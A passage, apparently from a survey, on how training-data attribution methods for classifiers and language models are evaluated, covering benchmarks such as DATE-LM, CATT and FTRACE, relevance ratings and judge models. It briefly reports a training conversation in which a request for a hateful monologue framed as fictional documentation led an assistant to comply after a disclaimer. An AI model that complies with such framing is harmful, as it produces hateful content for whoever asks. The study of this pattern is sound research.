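For an image generator, the evaluator can fine-tune the model on pictures of one subject, such as a particular cat, generate new pictures of that cat, and check whether the method ranks the fine-tuning pictures above the rest of the training data. But the generator learned what cats look like in general from its original training data. The fine-tuning pictures explain what is particular to this cat, so a method that also ranks pictures of other cats highly may be right about the rest of the image.

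### Recall@N and reciprocal rank

If a query has N true source documents, recall@N is the share of them that a method places in its top N. Reciprocal rank, the measure used in the C4 experiments, depends only on the position of the highest-ranked true document. Evaluators usually average both over queries.

The two measures can disagree about which list is better. Suppose that a query has three true documents.

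| Ranks of the true documents | Recall@3 | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 and 6 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

Reciprocal rank suits a user who reads only the top passage, while recall suits a user who wants to find every source, for instance to delete them all.

Some benchmarks instead report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true document ranks above a randomly chosen other document. The AUC can be high even when the list is useless. If ten true documents rank 101 to 110 among 10,010 candidates, the AUC is 0.99, but recall@10 is zero and a user who reads the first hundred documents sees none of the true ones.

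### Flipped labels

The oldest planted-cause test is finding label errors. The evaluator changes the labels of some training examples at random, trains a classifier, and checks whether a method ranks the altered examples highest. The method usually ranks examples by self-influence, the score an example gets when it is also the query. For influence functions, the magnitude of this score is ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z). A cat picture labelled "dog" conflicts with the correctly labelled cat pictures, so the model can fit it only by memorising it. Removing it should therefore raise the loss on it more than removing an ordinary example raises the loss on that example.

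In *dattri*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) ran this test on three image classifiers, each trained on 5,000 images. On handwritten digits, most methods did better than chance and some had an AUC close to 1. On CIFAR-10, only TRAK did better than chance. Gradient cosine failed on all three classifiers because the cosine between a vector and itself is always 1, so every example gets the same score. This test doesn't measure how well gradient cosine explains other queries, and gradient cosine is among the best methods in the tests on planted facts below.

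The test can't evaluate explanations because it involves no query that a user would ask about. A high self-influence score indicates that the model memorised an example, but not which of its other outputs the example affected. For a small neural network trained on the digits, most methods found flipped labels better than chance, but none predicted leave-one-out effects well, perhaps partly because of noise.

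The test also needs a simpler baseline. With gradient dot products, the self-influence of an example is the squared length of its gradient. If p is the probability that the model gives to the example's recorded label, this equals

(1 − p)² × squared length of the log-odds gradient

So the ranking depends heavily on p, as does the ordinary training loss, −log p. Sorting the examples by loss should find many of the same errors without computing gradients or a Hessian. Deng and colleagues compare attribution methods only with each other, so their results can't show whether any of them works better than sorting by loss.

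An evaluator can test explanations by systematically flipping labels in the training data. If every tabby cat is labelled "dog", the model should classify a new tabby as a dog, and a correct explanation of that mistake should list the mislabelled tabbies.

### Harmful answers among harmless ones

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for language models with three tasks: selecting training data, finding harmful training examples, and tracing facts. No method did best on all three.

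The selection task, which has no planted causes, measures whether the examples a method ranks highest are good material for further training, not whether they caused past outputs. Attribution methods had little advantage on this task. After one round of selection for a 1-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 49.8% with random data, 50.3% with either BM25 or gradient cosine, and 50.6% with a classifier that picks out educational text. Gradient cosine needed about ten times as much computation as BM25 or the classifier. When Jiao and colleagues selected data for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model, both gradient methods scored slightly below the random average on all three target tasks.

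The harmful-data task mixes between 66 and 97 harmful exchanges into 10,000 ordinary conversations. A harder version also includes up to 121 exchanges in which the user makes a harmful request and the assistant refuses. The table gives results for Pythia-1b, a small language model, with 70 harmful exchanges and 100 refusals from JailbreakBench. The measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 when every harmful example ranks above everything else and about 0.007 for a random order. LESS compares compressed gradients, and WildGuard is a language model trained to recognise harmful text.

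| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.999 | 0.396 |
| Gradient cosine | 1.000 | 0.434 |
| LESS | 1.000 | 0.484 |
| EK-FAC | 1.000 | 0.373 |
| Representation similarity | 0.986 | 0.578 |
| WildGuard | 0.989 | 0.972 |

Adding a hundred lookalikes, in which the assistant refuses a harmful request, lowers the attribution methods' scores from near-perfect to poor. The methods had apparently been detecting text that resembles a harmful exchange, whether or not the assistant complied, which the easier test without lookalikes would not reveal. If refusals affect the model's harmful answers at all, they should make them less likely, so a method that ranks refusals near the top gets the direction of their effect wrong.

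The near-perfect scores also depend on what the query contains. Jiao and colleagues used harmful answers from the dataset. When they instead used harmful answers the model had written, the gradient methods' scores on the easier version fell to between 0.002 and 0.007, no better than a random order. They attribute this to noisy gradients and recommend using the dataset's answers. That is sensible for cleaning a dataset, but someone who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer has only that answer to use.

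Another possible reason for the drop is that most of the harmful answers would probably have occurred without the planted examples, because of something in the original training data. A Pythia model trained without any planted examples gave fully harmful responses to 33.3% of the JailbreakBench prompts, compared with 38.7% for one trained with them. For answers that would have occurred anyway, listing the planted examples would be a mistake, but the benchmark would count it as a success.

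### Facts with known sources

In 2022, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues proposed testing attribution methods on fact tracing, which means finding the training examples that state a fact the model has produced. They built FTRACE, the benchmark behind the FTRACE-TREX removal test. On FTRACE, BM25 was better at finding the supporting sentences than gradient methods were. Chang and colleagues got the same result at a much larger scale.

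Jiao and colleagues reran the test with 285 facts and 6,708 training examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, BM25 had a recall@50 of 0.866, compared with 0.257 for gradient cosine, the best gradient method. They argue that FTRACE favours text search because a sentence that states a fact usually shares words with the question about it.

Their alternative was to plant false facts. For each of 20 pairs of entities, such as Microsoft and Google, they replaced one with the other in half of the training examples whose answer was the original entity. One altered example says that caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, comes from Canada. A model that has learned to substitute Canada for Italy may answer "Canada" when asked where Pietro Ferrero died. That question shares almost no words with the sentence about cheese, so BM25 can match little besides the answer.

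The control models support this design, since Llama-3.1-8B gave the substituted answer to 43.6% of the test questions after training on the altered facts and to 1.9% after training without them. The table shows how well each method found the altered examples for that model. The last column gives the share of substituted answers that remained after Jiao and colleagues removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity and retrained.

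| Method | Recall@50 | Mean reciprocal rank | Substituted answers remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.313 | 0.826 | 27.3% |
| Representation similarity | 0.625 | 0.965 | 20.2% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.226 | 0.303 | 32.5% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.626 | 0.970 | 1.0% |
| LESS | 0.491 | 0.991 | 23.0% |

LESS has the best reciprocal rank but the third-best recall. Even a perfect method might not reach a recall of 1, because each pair has about 60 altered examples on average and the list holds only 50. Representation similarity, which Jiao and colleagues class as a baseline, has higher recall than two of the three gradient methods in the table, although they write that attribution methods consistently outperform the baselines on this task.

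Representation similarity and gradient cosine found the altered examples equally well, but removing their top picks had very different effects, possibly because gradient cosine picked out the examples that mattered most. However, every method produced a large drop, and much of it seems to come from retraining, since removing ten of about 60 examples should leave the substitution mostly intact. Jiao and colleagues chose queries that the original model answered with the substituted entity every time, and a retrained model may answer many of them differently even if nothing is removed. They averaged over five rounds of answering after retraining, which doesn't reduce the noise from retraining itself.

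### CATT: changing one property at a time

BM25 does better than gradient methods on FTRACE and worse than most of them on the substituted facts, but the two tests differ in too many ways to tell why. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* introduces the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), a collection of training sets that differ in how many documents state each fact, how many facts there are, or whether they contain distractors. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on each set three times, with the data in a different order each time.

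The function task adds new words to the model's vocabulary. The training documents explain, for instance, that the function f7 returns v7 for every input. Another language model wrote these documents as tutorials, test files, cheat sheets and other kinds of text, each about 140 words long. A query reads "The output of f7(67) is". No document about f7 contains the phrase "the output of" or an input between 1 and 100, so the model can't answer by completing a memorised sentence. The distractors do use this phrase. Each is a single line, such as "The output of g7(12) is v7", that has the right format and answer but concerns another function.

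In the routing task, the documents teach invented rules for sorting objects. One rule sends suitcases with a red strap to the Birch queue and all others to the Cedar queue, whether or not they are torn, locked or heavy. The query uses the word "valise", which isn't in the documents, and describes a combination of properties that the model hasn't seen. Yu and colleagues left out the models trained on one document per rule because their answers were close to chance, so there was no learned behavior to explain.

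The table gives recall@N for the function task with 50 facts and no distractors. The expected recall of a random ranking is 0.02 throughout.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, usual compression | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, light compression | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
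| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Representation similarity | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Sources are harder to recover when there are more documents per fact, but for TRAK much of the drop in recall comes from compressing the gradients. The usual version of TRAK reduces each gradient to 4,000 numbers. With 126,976 numbers, recall still falls as the number of documents per fact grows, but only to 0.51.

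As redundancy increases from left to right, the model also sees each document fewer times. Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps at about 1,000, so the model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact and only four times when there were 50. Fewer passes could account for some of the decline. An evaluator could separate the two effects by also training models that see each document equally often.

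Distractors lowered recall more. TRAK's recall fell to 0.01 or less at every level of redundancy, and EK-FAC's ranged from 0.01 to 0.18. BM25 stayed at 0.89 or above because only the true documents contain the name f7. On the routing task, no gradient method exceeded 0.32, and BM25 again scored 1.00 because the query shares the property words with the rule. Doubling the number of facts from 50 to 100 usually had a smaller effect, although with ten documents per fact it lowered EK-FAC's recall on the function task from 0.67 to 0.22.

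### How averaging hides the evidence

Gradient methods can score each token (a word or piece of a word) in a document before combining these scores into one for the whole document. On CATT, the evidence is in a few tokens, mainly the answer, and the rest of the document adds noise, a problem Yu and colleagues call dilution.

Suppose, for example, that each document has 200 tokens whose scores vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1, except for five tokens in the true document that score 5 each. The true document's average over all 200 tokens is 25/200 = 0.125. The average for any document varies by 1/√200 ≈ 0.07, so many irrelevant documents will score higher by chance. Averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens gives about 3.7 for the true document and about 2.1 for an irrelevant one. These averages vary by only about 0.2, so the true document stands out clearly.

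The usual loss gives a low score to an answer token that the model has learned well, so selecting the top tokens isn't enough in that case. Yu and colleagues therefore switched to log-odds, as in the FTRACE-TREX removal test. With log-odds, on the function task without distractors, answer tokens appeared among the top ten at least five times as often as expected by chance.

The table shows how the two changes affected the gradient dot product's recall@N in one model trained with distractors and 50 documents per fact.

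| | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

For six methods that can score individual tokens, the two changes together raised average recall by between 35 percentage points (TrackStar) and 72 (the gradient dot product).

Part of the improvement with distractors comes from the length of the documents rather than their wording. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a fact document about 240, so when a method divides by length, one strong token counts about 20 times as much in a distractor. When Yu and colleagues added up the token scores without dividing, the gradient dot product with log-odds and all tokens had an average recall of 0.85 on the sets with distractors, compared with 0.05 when they divided by length. Testing distractors as long as the fact documents would isolate the harm done by similar wording.

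The changes helped less on the routing task. EK-FAC remained the best gradient method, but its recall fell from 0.87 with five documents per rule to 0.41 with 50, so redundancy was still a problem. Choosing how many tokens to keep is difficult outside a benchmark because the true sources are unknown, so nobody can check which number works best.

### Supporting text and causal influence

A document can state a fact without having taught it to the model, as the removal and tail-patch tests showed. Jiao and colleagues found a sharper contrast when they reran FTRACE. On Llama-3.1-8B, LESS had a recall@50 of 0.036, compared with 0.866 for BM25. But when they removed each method's top ten examples and retrained the model, it answered 29% of the facts correctly without LESS's choices and 39% without BM25's. The result again lacks a control retrained on all the data, but that can't explain why accuracy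 was lower after removing the choices of LESS, which found almost none of the supporting text.

Inventing the facts solves part of this problem. If f7 appears only in 50 planted documents, the model must have learned what f7 returns from at least one of them. But recall@N treats all 50 as equally responsible. Suppose the model learned the fact from ten of them and the other 40 changed nothing. A method that ranks those ten first and puts the other 40 at the bottom gets a recall of 10/50 = 0.2, while BM25 gets 1.00 for listing every document that mentions f7.

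Documents outside the planted set can also affect the model's answer. Documents about other functions may teach the model that a function returns one of the new answer words, which it needs to know to answer the query about f7. A distractor might also contribute, because training on "The output of g7(12) is v7" makes the model more likely to write v7 after the opening words of the query. Models trained without distractors still learned the functions, so the distractors aren't necessary, but they may have raised the probability of v7 in models trained on them. If so, a method that gives them some credit is partly right. Retraining without the distractors for g7, and separately without the documents for f7, would show how much each group contributes.

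### When the planted examples are too easy to find

BM25's perfect scores on CATT show that a method can pass a planted-cause test without using the model. Tests that plant trigger phrases have the same weakness, since searching for the phrase finds every example that contains it. Jiao and colleagues changed the wording of the planted examples by substituting entities. This makes text search less effective, but a method that succeeds may still not have detected a cause.

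A more direct check is to have each method score the planted documents on the control model, which never trained on them, so they can't have caused anything it does. If the method still ranks them at the top for the same queries, it is responding to their content, and only the improvement from the control to the trained model is evidence that the method detects what the model learned from them.

Planted examples are also unusual in ways that may help a method find them. In CATT, a method has to search at most a few thousand documents, all from the last stage of training. A fact that a model learned naturally may have sources scattered over hundreds of millions of passages, many of them seen long before training ended. Planting can also change the model. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-4B scored 49.5% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The fine-tuned models that Yu and colleagues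 checked scored between 19.7% and 33.9%. A method that works on such a model may not work on one that learned a few new facts without losing so much of its general knowledge and reasoning ability.

An evaluator can reduce these differences by mixing the planted documents into a large amount of ordinary text, spreading them throughout training, and varying how often each fact appears. Lookalikes should match the planted documents in length as well as wording. If recall drops as the planted documents become more like ordinary training data, the scores from the easier versions probably overstate how well the method would find natural causes.

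## Class labels, raters and language-model judges

Many evaluators skip retraining and planted data and check only whether the listed examples look right. If the model classifies a picture as a cat, they expect the top-ranked training example to be a cat. If it answers a question about breast cancer, they expect a passage about breast cancer. These checks are feasible even for the largest models because a program can compare labels and a person can read passages, but most of them measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

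### Three minimal requirements

*Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) studies explanations that support a prediction by showing the most similar training example. It proposes three tests that any such method should pass.

- **Identical class test.** The top-ranked training example must belong to the class that the model predicted for the query. The score is the share of queries that pass.
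- **Identical subclass test.** The evaluator randomly merges the dataset's classes into two groups and trains a model to tell the groups apart. The top-ranked example must then come from the query's original class. If cats and frogs are in the same group, a picture of a cat should bring up a cat and not a frog. Only queries that the model classifies correctly count.
- **Model randomization test.** The evaluator ranks the training examples once with the trained model and once with a copy whose weights are random. The rank correlation between the two lists should be close to zero, because the random copy has learned nothing.

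Hanawa and colleagues classify the randomization test as a check on faithfulness and the other two as checks on plausibility. They used logistic regression and neural networks on two image datasets, two text datasets and two tabular datasets. For each test, they trained a model on part of the data, drew 500 queries, and repeated the procedure ten times. The table gives average success rates.

| Method | Randomization test | Same class | Same subclass |
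|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence functions | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Influence functions, normalised | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradient dot product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Hanawa and colleagues conclude that only gradient cosine does well on all three tests, and they recommend it for similarity-based explanation.

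The raw-input row shows how little the class tests depend on the model. Images with similar pixels often show the same kind of thing, so comparing pixels passes the class test 61.5% of the time and the subclass test about twice as often as influence functions do. The pixel comparison gives identical rankings in the randomization test because it never uses the model's weights.

The cosine over all hidden layers also fails, with a correlation above 0.7 on some datasets, although it has the second-best subclass score. A network with random weights probably still maps similar inputs to similar internal vectors, especially in its early layers. Part of the measured similarity would then come from the inputs rather than from what the model learned.

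### Large gradients and labels

Influence functions and gradient dot products do poorly because large gradients inflate their scores, as also happens with long passages of text. Suppose a training picture closely matches the query, with a cosine of 0.8 and a gradient of length 1, while an odd picture that the model fits badly has a cosine of 0.05 and a gradient of length 50. Leaving out the length of the query's gradient, which is the same for both, the match scores 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and the odd picture scores 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The odd picture will also outrank good matches for most other queries where its cosine is slightly positive.

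On CIFAR-10, Hanawa and colleagues found that influence functions and gradient dot products repeatedly chose the few training images with very large gradients, whatever their class. Normalising by vector length removes this problem, which raises the class score of influence functions from 0.372 to 0.779.

An evaluator can detect this failure without labels by counting how many different examples appear across all the lists. The *quanda* toolkit (Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues, 2024) includes a measure of this, top-k cardinality, which divides the number of distinct examples by the total number of places on the lists. With 500 queries and ten places each, a method that keeps returning the same 25 examples scores 25/5,000 = 0.005. A separate random ranking of a large dataset for each query scores close to 1, so a high score rules out only this failure.

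Gradient cosine's near-perfect class score has a different explanation. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the product of the input x and a residual r, which is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the label. The cosine between two gradients then splits into two factors:

gradient cosine = cos(r, r′) · cos(x, x′)

Suppose a model classifies pictures as cat, dog or frog. For the query, it gives these classes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and predicts "cat", so r = (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1). A training picture labelled "cat" with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has r′ = (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and the first factor is 0.98. A training picture labelled "dog" with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 has r′ = (0.2, −0.3, 0.1), and the first factor is −0.65. Pixel values are usually non-negative, which makes the second factor positive, so the cat picture outranks the dog picture even if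 the dog picture looks much more like the query.

Gradient cosine therefore gets the training label and the predicted class as part of its input, and the class test checks whether the two match. Hanawa and colleagues confirmed that the residual factor also matters in deep networks. The residual factor alone did no better than chance on the subclass test, so gradient cosine's score of 0.753 on that test must come from the rest of the gradient, which makes it more informative than its score on the class test.

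### What a pass or a failure means

A worthless method can pass the class test or the randomization test. A program could discard every training example whose label differs from the predicted class and pick one of the rest at random. It would score 1.000 on the class test, slightly above gradient cosine. Another program could use the model's weights as the seed for a random shuffle of the training data. It would pass the randomization test because its rankings for the trained and random models would be unrelated.

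The randomization test also compares entire rankings, but a user sees only the top few examples. A method could reorder thousands of irrelevant examples and still return the same first ten for both models, so an evaluator should report the overlap between the two top-ten lists as well.

A failure is easier to interpret when the explanation is supposed to be a similar training example. If a method picks a dog as the training picture most like a cat, it has probably got the similarity wrong. Hanawa and colleagues also argue that such explanations do practical harm, because people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make an error, and an absurd explanation can make a correct prediction look wrong.

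An explanation that makes a causal claim can be faithful and still fail the class test. Suppose an annotator labelled a picture of a tabby cat "frog". Training on it lowers the model's score for "cat" on similar pictures and barely changes its score for "dog". If "dog" was a close second for a new tabby, the model may now call that tabby a dog. Deleting the mislabelled picture would correct the mistake, so a faithful explanation should list it. But the picture's label is "frog" and the prediction is "dog", so the explanation fails the test.

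The same mismatch may affect influence functions. If an odd picture with a large gradient did change many of the model's predictions, ranking it first for queries of every class would be accurate. A score of 0.372 can't show how often this happened.

Hanawa and colleagues apply the subclass test only to correct predictions, because if a model classifies a cat as a vehicle, no training example labelled "vehicle" shares the cat's original class. A high subclass score therefore provides no evidence about explanations of mistakes, which are often the ones users want most.

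Evaluators also need to compare the top example's label with the predicted class, not the true class. Suppose a model calls a tabby a dog because it learned from tabbies labelled "dog". Those examples match the prediction, so an evaluator who uses the true class by mistake will count every good explanation of this error as a failure.

### Asking people to rate passages

A language model's training passages seldom have class labels, so evaluators have to read them. OLMoTrace is a tool for OLMo, an open language model trained on 4.6 trillion tokens. It highlights phrases in the model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) had a human expert rate the first five documents for each of 98 conversations on a scale from 0 to 3.

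| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A different topic | Symptoms of a heart attack |
| 1 | A broader topic, or too little information | Cancer in general |
| 2 | The right topic in a slightly different context | A side effect of breast cancer treatment |
| 3 | A direct match in topic and scope | A symptom specific to breast cancer |

The first document scored 1.90 on average, and the first five averaged 1.43. If scores of 2 and 3 count as relevant, 63.0% of the first documents and 46.2% of the first five were relevant.

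These ratings measure how well OLMoTrace finds documents on the same topic. The tool ranks its matches with BM25, using the prompt and answer together as the query, and doesn't use the model's weights. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence that it is true. An attribution method with a mean rating of 1.90 would therefore have shown only that it can find documents on the same topic, which a text search can also do.

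With a single rater, the evaluator also can't tell how much the scores depend on who gave them. Two raters should judge at least some of the same passages, and the evaluator should correct their agreement for chance. Suppose two people each call 70% of passages relevant and agree on 80% of all passages. If they had answered independently at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.52, which is only moderate. For a scale with several points, weighted kappa penalizes a disagreement between 0 and 3 more than one between 2 and 3.

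Raters agree more when they have practised on the specific question. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) describes such practice for a related task, judging whether a source document supports a model's statement. Nine full-time annotators trained in stages. The researchers analysed a pilot round, changed the instructions where errors were common, inspected another portion of the ratings, and had the annotators collect cases they found hard to decide. A study of training-example explanations could use the same process.

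A comparison of several methods then goes as follows.

1. For each query, pool the top few examples from every method and baseline, and remove duplicates. An example that two methods share gets one rating, which counts for both.
2. Show the rater the query, the model's answer and one passage at a time, in random order. Hide the name of the method, the rank and the attribution score.
3. Give a written definition and an example for each point on the scale.
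4. Average the ratings within each query, then over queries. Five passages for one query are not five independent observations, so the evaluator should resample whole queries to estimate the uncertainty.

### Language models as judges

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rate the documents on the same scale. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with the expert's and were slightly lower on average, at 1.73 for first documents and 1.28 for the first five. The researchers had tried various judge models and prompts and kept the combination that agreed best with the expert, so agreement on new conversations would probably be somewhat lower.

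They then used the judge to tune OLMoTrace. The final settings raised the judge's average rating from 1.73 to 1.82 for first documents and from 1.28 to 1.50 for the first five. The gain for first documents is small for a sample of 98 conversations. If ratings have a standard deviation of about 1, each average has a standard error of about 0.1, although comparing the same conversations reduces the uncertainty in the difference. The expert did not rate the final version, so the evidence that it improved depends on the judge's ratings matching the expert's.

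Li and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge to compare LoRIF with LoGRA, an earlier influence method that needs more storage. For each of 1,000 queries per model, they retrieved the top-ranked training example from each method. The judge saw the query and both examples, cut to 2,000 characters, but not the attribution scores. It rated each example from 1 (completely irrelevant) to 5 (a nearly identical problem or task).

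| | OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF | OLMo-3-7B, LoGRA | Apertus-70B, LoRIF | Apertus-70B, LoGRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean relevance | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.91 | 2.24 |
| Completely irrelevant | 17.8% | 31.7% | 16.0% | 41.3% |
| Score of 4 or 5 | 39.1% | 25.2% | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Rated above the other method | 35.1% | 8.0% | 40.8% | 9.1% |

The methods tied on 56.9% of the OLMo queries and 50.1% of the Apertus queries. Many of these ties arose because both methods retrieved the same example, as they did for 26.7% of the OLMo queries and 31.7% of the Apertus queries. The methods chose different examples for the other 733 of the 1,000 OLMo queries. If every query with a shared example was counted as a tie, LoRIF did better on 48% of these 733, LoGRA on 11%, and they tied on 41%.

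Some of the low-scoring retrievals were strange. For a group theory question about matrices, LoGRA's top example was a request for Wonder Woman's Amazon Prime password, while LoRIF's was a problem about a matrix and its transpose.

LoRIF's lead in relevance is too large to be chance, but it more likely comes from a larger projection than from a better formula. LoRIF compresses the stored gradients, which let Li and colleagues keep a projection with 64 times as many dimensions as LoGRA's on OLMo. With projections of equal size, LoRIF scored slightly below LoGRA on the tail-patch test. Compression is still an advantage for users with limited storage, because it lets them keep a larger projection.

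The order of the examples could also have affected the ratings. Language-model judges sometimes favour whichever candidate comes first, and Li and colleagues don't mention swapping the two when they describe their protocol. An evaluator can run each comparison in both orders, or have the judge rate each example separately. It also makes sense to have people rate a sample of the same pairs, excluding any used to choose the judge's prompt, and to report their agreement with the judge.

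### Does looking relevant count as evidence?

The main objection to all these ratings is that neither a person nor a language model can tell by reading whether a training example caused a model's output. They judge how similar the two texts are. Search engines are built to find similar texts, so they can score highest, as BM25 does when the task is to find passages that state a fact. Li and colleagues' own results show this problem on OLMo-3-7B.

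| Method | Judged relevance | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 2.83 | 0.144% |
| LoGRA | 2.49 | 0.546% |
| LoRIF | 3.04 | 0.986% |

Representation similarity beats LoGRA on relevance, but LoGRA's examples have nearly four times as much effect on the model. The tail-patch test favours gradient methods, so this doesn't prove that LoGRA's examples contributed more to the original answers. But it shows that an evaluator who relied on relevance alone could pick the method whose examples affect the model less.

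People can also be wrong about what a model uses. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make this argument about explanations that highlight input words in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*. They trained a model on a multiple-choice reading test, and it got 65.7% of the answers right. When they deleted the questions and left only the documents and answer options, the model kept its original answer 64.0% of the time. For many of these answers, the faithful explanation might well be one that ignores the question, even though a person would expect a good explanation to highlight it.

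Experts' judgments of training data have a similar weakness. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on building better training sets, 16 AI graduate students and professors rated 499 documents as good or bad candidates for training a language model. *DataComp-LM* compared automatic filters by how well they matched these ratings and by the accuracy of the resulting models, and concluded that human intuition may not reliably identify the most useful documents. The raters judged only general quality, and the source of a particular answer is presumably even harder to judge by reading.

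Defenders of relevance ratings can reply that an explanation is for a reader, and is of little use if nobody can connect it to the query. Someone who asks about group theory and is shown a training example requesting Wonder Woman's password can't learn anything from it, even if deleting that example would change the model's answer. On this view, relevance is necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient.

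One of Li and colleagues' cases tests this reply. They searched for training examples that LoRIF and LoGRA both ranked first for many queries and that representation similarity missed. They found a conversation in which a user asks for a hateful monologue, framing the request as neutral documentation of a fictional future. The assistant considers the safety concerns, adds a disclaimer, and writes the monologue. The queries for which both methods ranked this conversation first were about other sensitive subjects, such as the psychological effects of verbal abuse and a case of legal negligence. A rater would probably give the conversation a low score for most of these queries.

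Li and colleagues suggest that the model learned a pattern of complying after a disclaimer. Some examples that look irrelevant, like this one, are useful if the explanation states the connection, and a developer could then rewrite them. But the pattern was proposed after the fact, and an example with a very large gradient would also turn up for many unrelated queries. To test which account is right, a developer would have to delete or rewrite the example, retrain, and compare the answers to those queries with a control.

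A relevant-looking list is stronger evidence of faithfulness the less often an unfaithful method would produce one. Suppose that faithful lists look relevant 80% of the time.

| Unfaithful alternative | How often its lists look relevant | Effect of seeing a relevant list on the odds of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A gradient method with a bug that scrambles its scores | 5% | Multiplied by 16 |
| A text search | 95% | Multiplied by 0.84 |

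These invented numbers show why both sides have a point. A gradient method isn't designed to find similar text, so when it does, that is good evidence that the code works and that the scores reflect something in the model. Ju and colleagues accept a version of this argument for methods that never see human annotations. A text search returns similar text by design, so the relevance of its passages is not evidence that they affected the model. The argument also fails once developers tune a gradient method for higher relevance ratings, since the tuning may simply turn it into a text search.

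Relevance ratings are most useful for finding broken methods. They are much weaker evidence for choosing between two methods that both return sensible passages, because the more faithful method may return less obvious passages. Testing whether relevant examples help people make better decisions requires a separate study in which people use the examples to make decisions.

### Controls for a rating study

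Every rating study should include BM25 and a text-embedding model independent of the model under study, and mix their passages with the attribution method's. If raters prefer the search results, the attribution method may still be more faithful, but its relevance score isn't evidence in its favor. OLMoTrace's ratings are effectively a baseline of this kind, while Li and colleagues' experiment lacks one. A judged relevance of 3.04 would be stronger evidence for a method if BM25 scored 2 on the same queries than if it scored 4.

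Another control is to run the attribution method on a copy of the model with random weights and have raters judge those examples too. This checks whether training made the list look better, while the randomization test checks only whether the two lists differ. If raters score both lists the same, the examples' relevance comes from the inputs or from the method itself. For a fine-tuned model, the copy from before fine-tuning is a more demanding comparison, because it already represents language well but hasn't been trained on the examples under study.

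Random examples from the same topic or class are also a useful baseline. A method that returns a random algebra problem for every algebra question would score 3 on Li and colleagues' scale, for "same broad topic". Only a score above this level suggests that a method has found something specific to the query.

Finally, raters should answer a separate question about each property that a single relevance score would combine, because a passage can score high on one and low on another. The table applies three such questions to passages that TrackStar retrieved in the C4 experiments.

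| Question | Biography of Alemayehu G. Mariam, for where Alemayehu Shumye died | Statement that van Scheltema was born in Amsterdam, for his native language | Description of London's Victoria Park, for its country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the passage about the same subject? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it give a reason to believe the answer? | No | Partly | Yes |
| Does it share names or unusual phrases with the query? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

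The biography would score low on relevance, yet it may be the most accurate of the three explanations. A user who wants to check an answer needs the second question, while an engineer who suspects that the model guesses from names should look for passages that share names but don't support the answer.

A program can answer the third question by counting shared words. The evaluator can then group passages with similar overlap and compare methods within each group. If an attribution method's advantage in rated relevance disappears, the raters were probably responding to the shared words. If it remains, the method has found related text that word matching misses, although an embedding model might have found it too.

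## Whether explanations help people and decisions

To test whether an explanation is useful, an evaluator needs a task with an outcome they can score. Four kinds of task suit training-example explanations.

| Task | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Decide whether to accept a prediction | Right predictions accepted, wrong ones rejected |
| Predict what the model will do | Share of the model's outputs guessed correctly |
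| Find a fault in the training data | Share of people who find it, and the model's accuracy after their repair |
| Choose data for a training run | Performance of the resulting model at a given total cost |

Satisfaction and stated trust don't measure whether an explanation improves people's decisions. Suppose an explanation leads people to accept 90% of a model's predictions instead of 70%, with the same rise for right and wrong predictions. They trust the model more but are no better at noticing its mistakes. People can also prefer the less helpful explanation. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports that 11 of 26 participants preferred explanations that mark which parts of the input contributed to the prediction over explanations that show training examples. Seven of those 11 had made more accurate decisions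 with the training examples.

### A study in which examples helped

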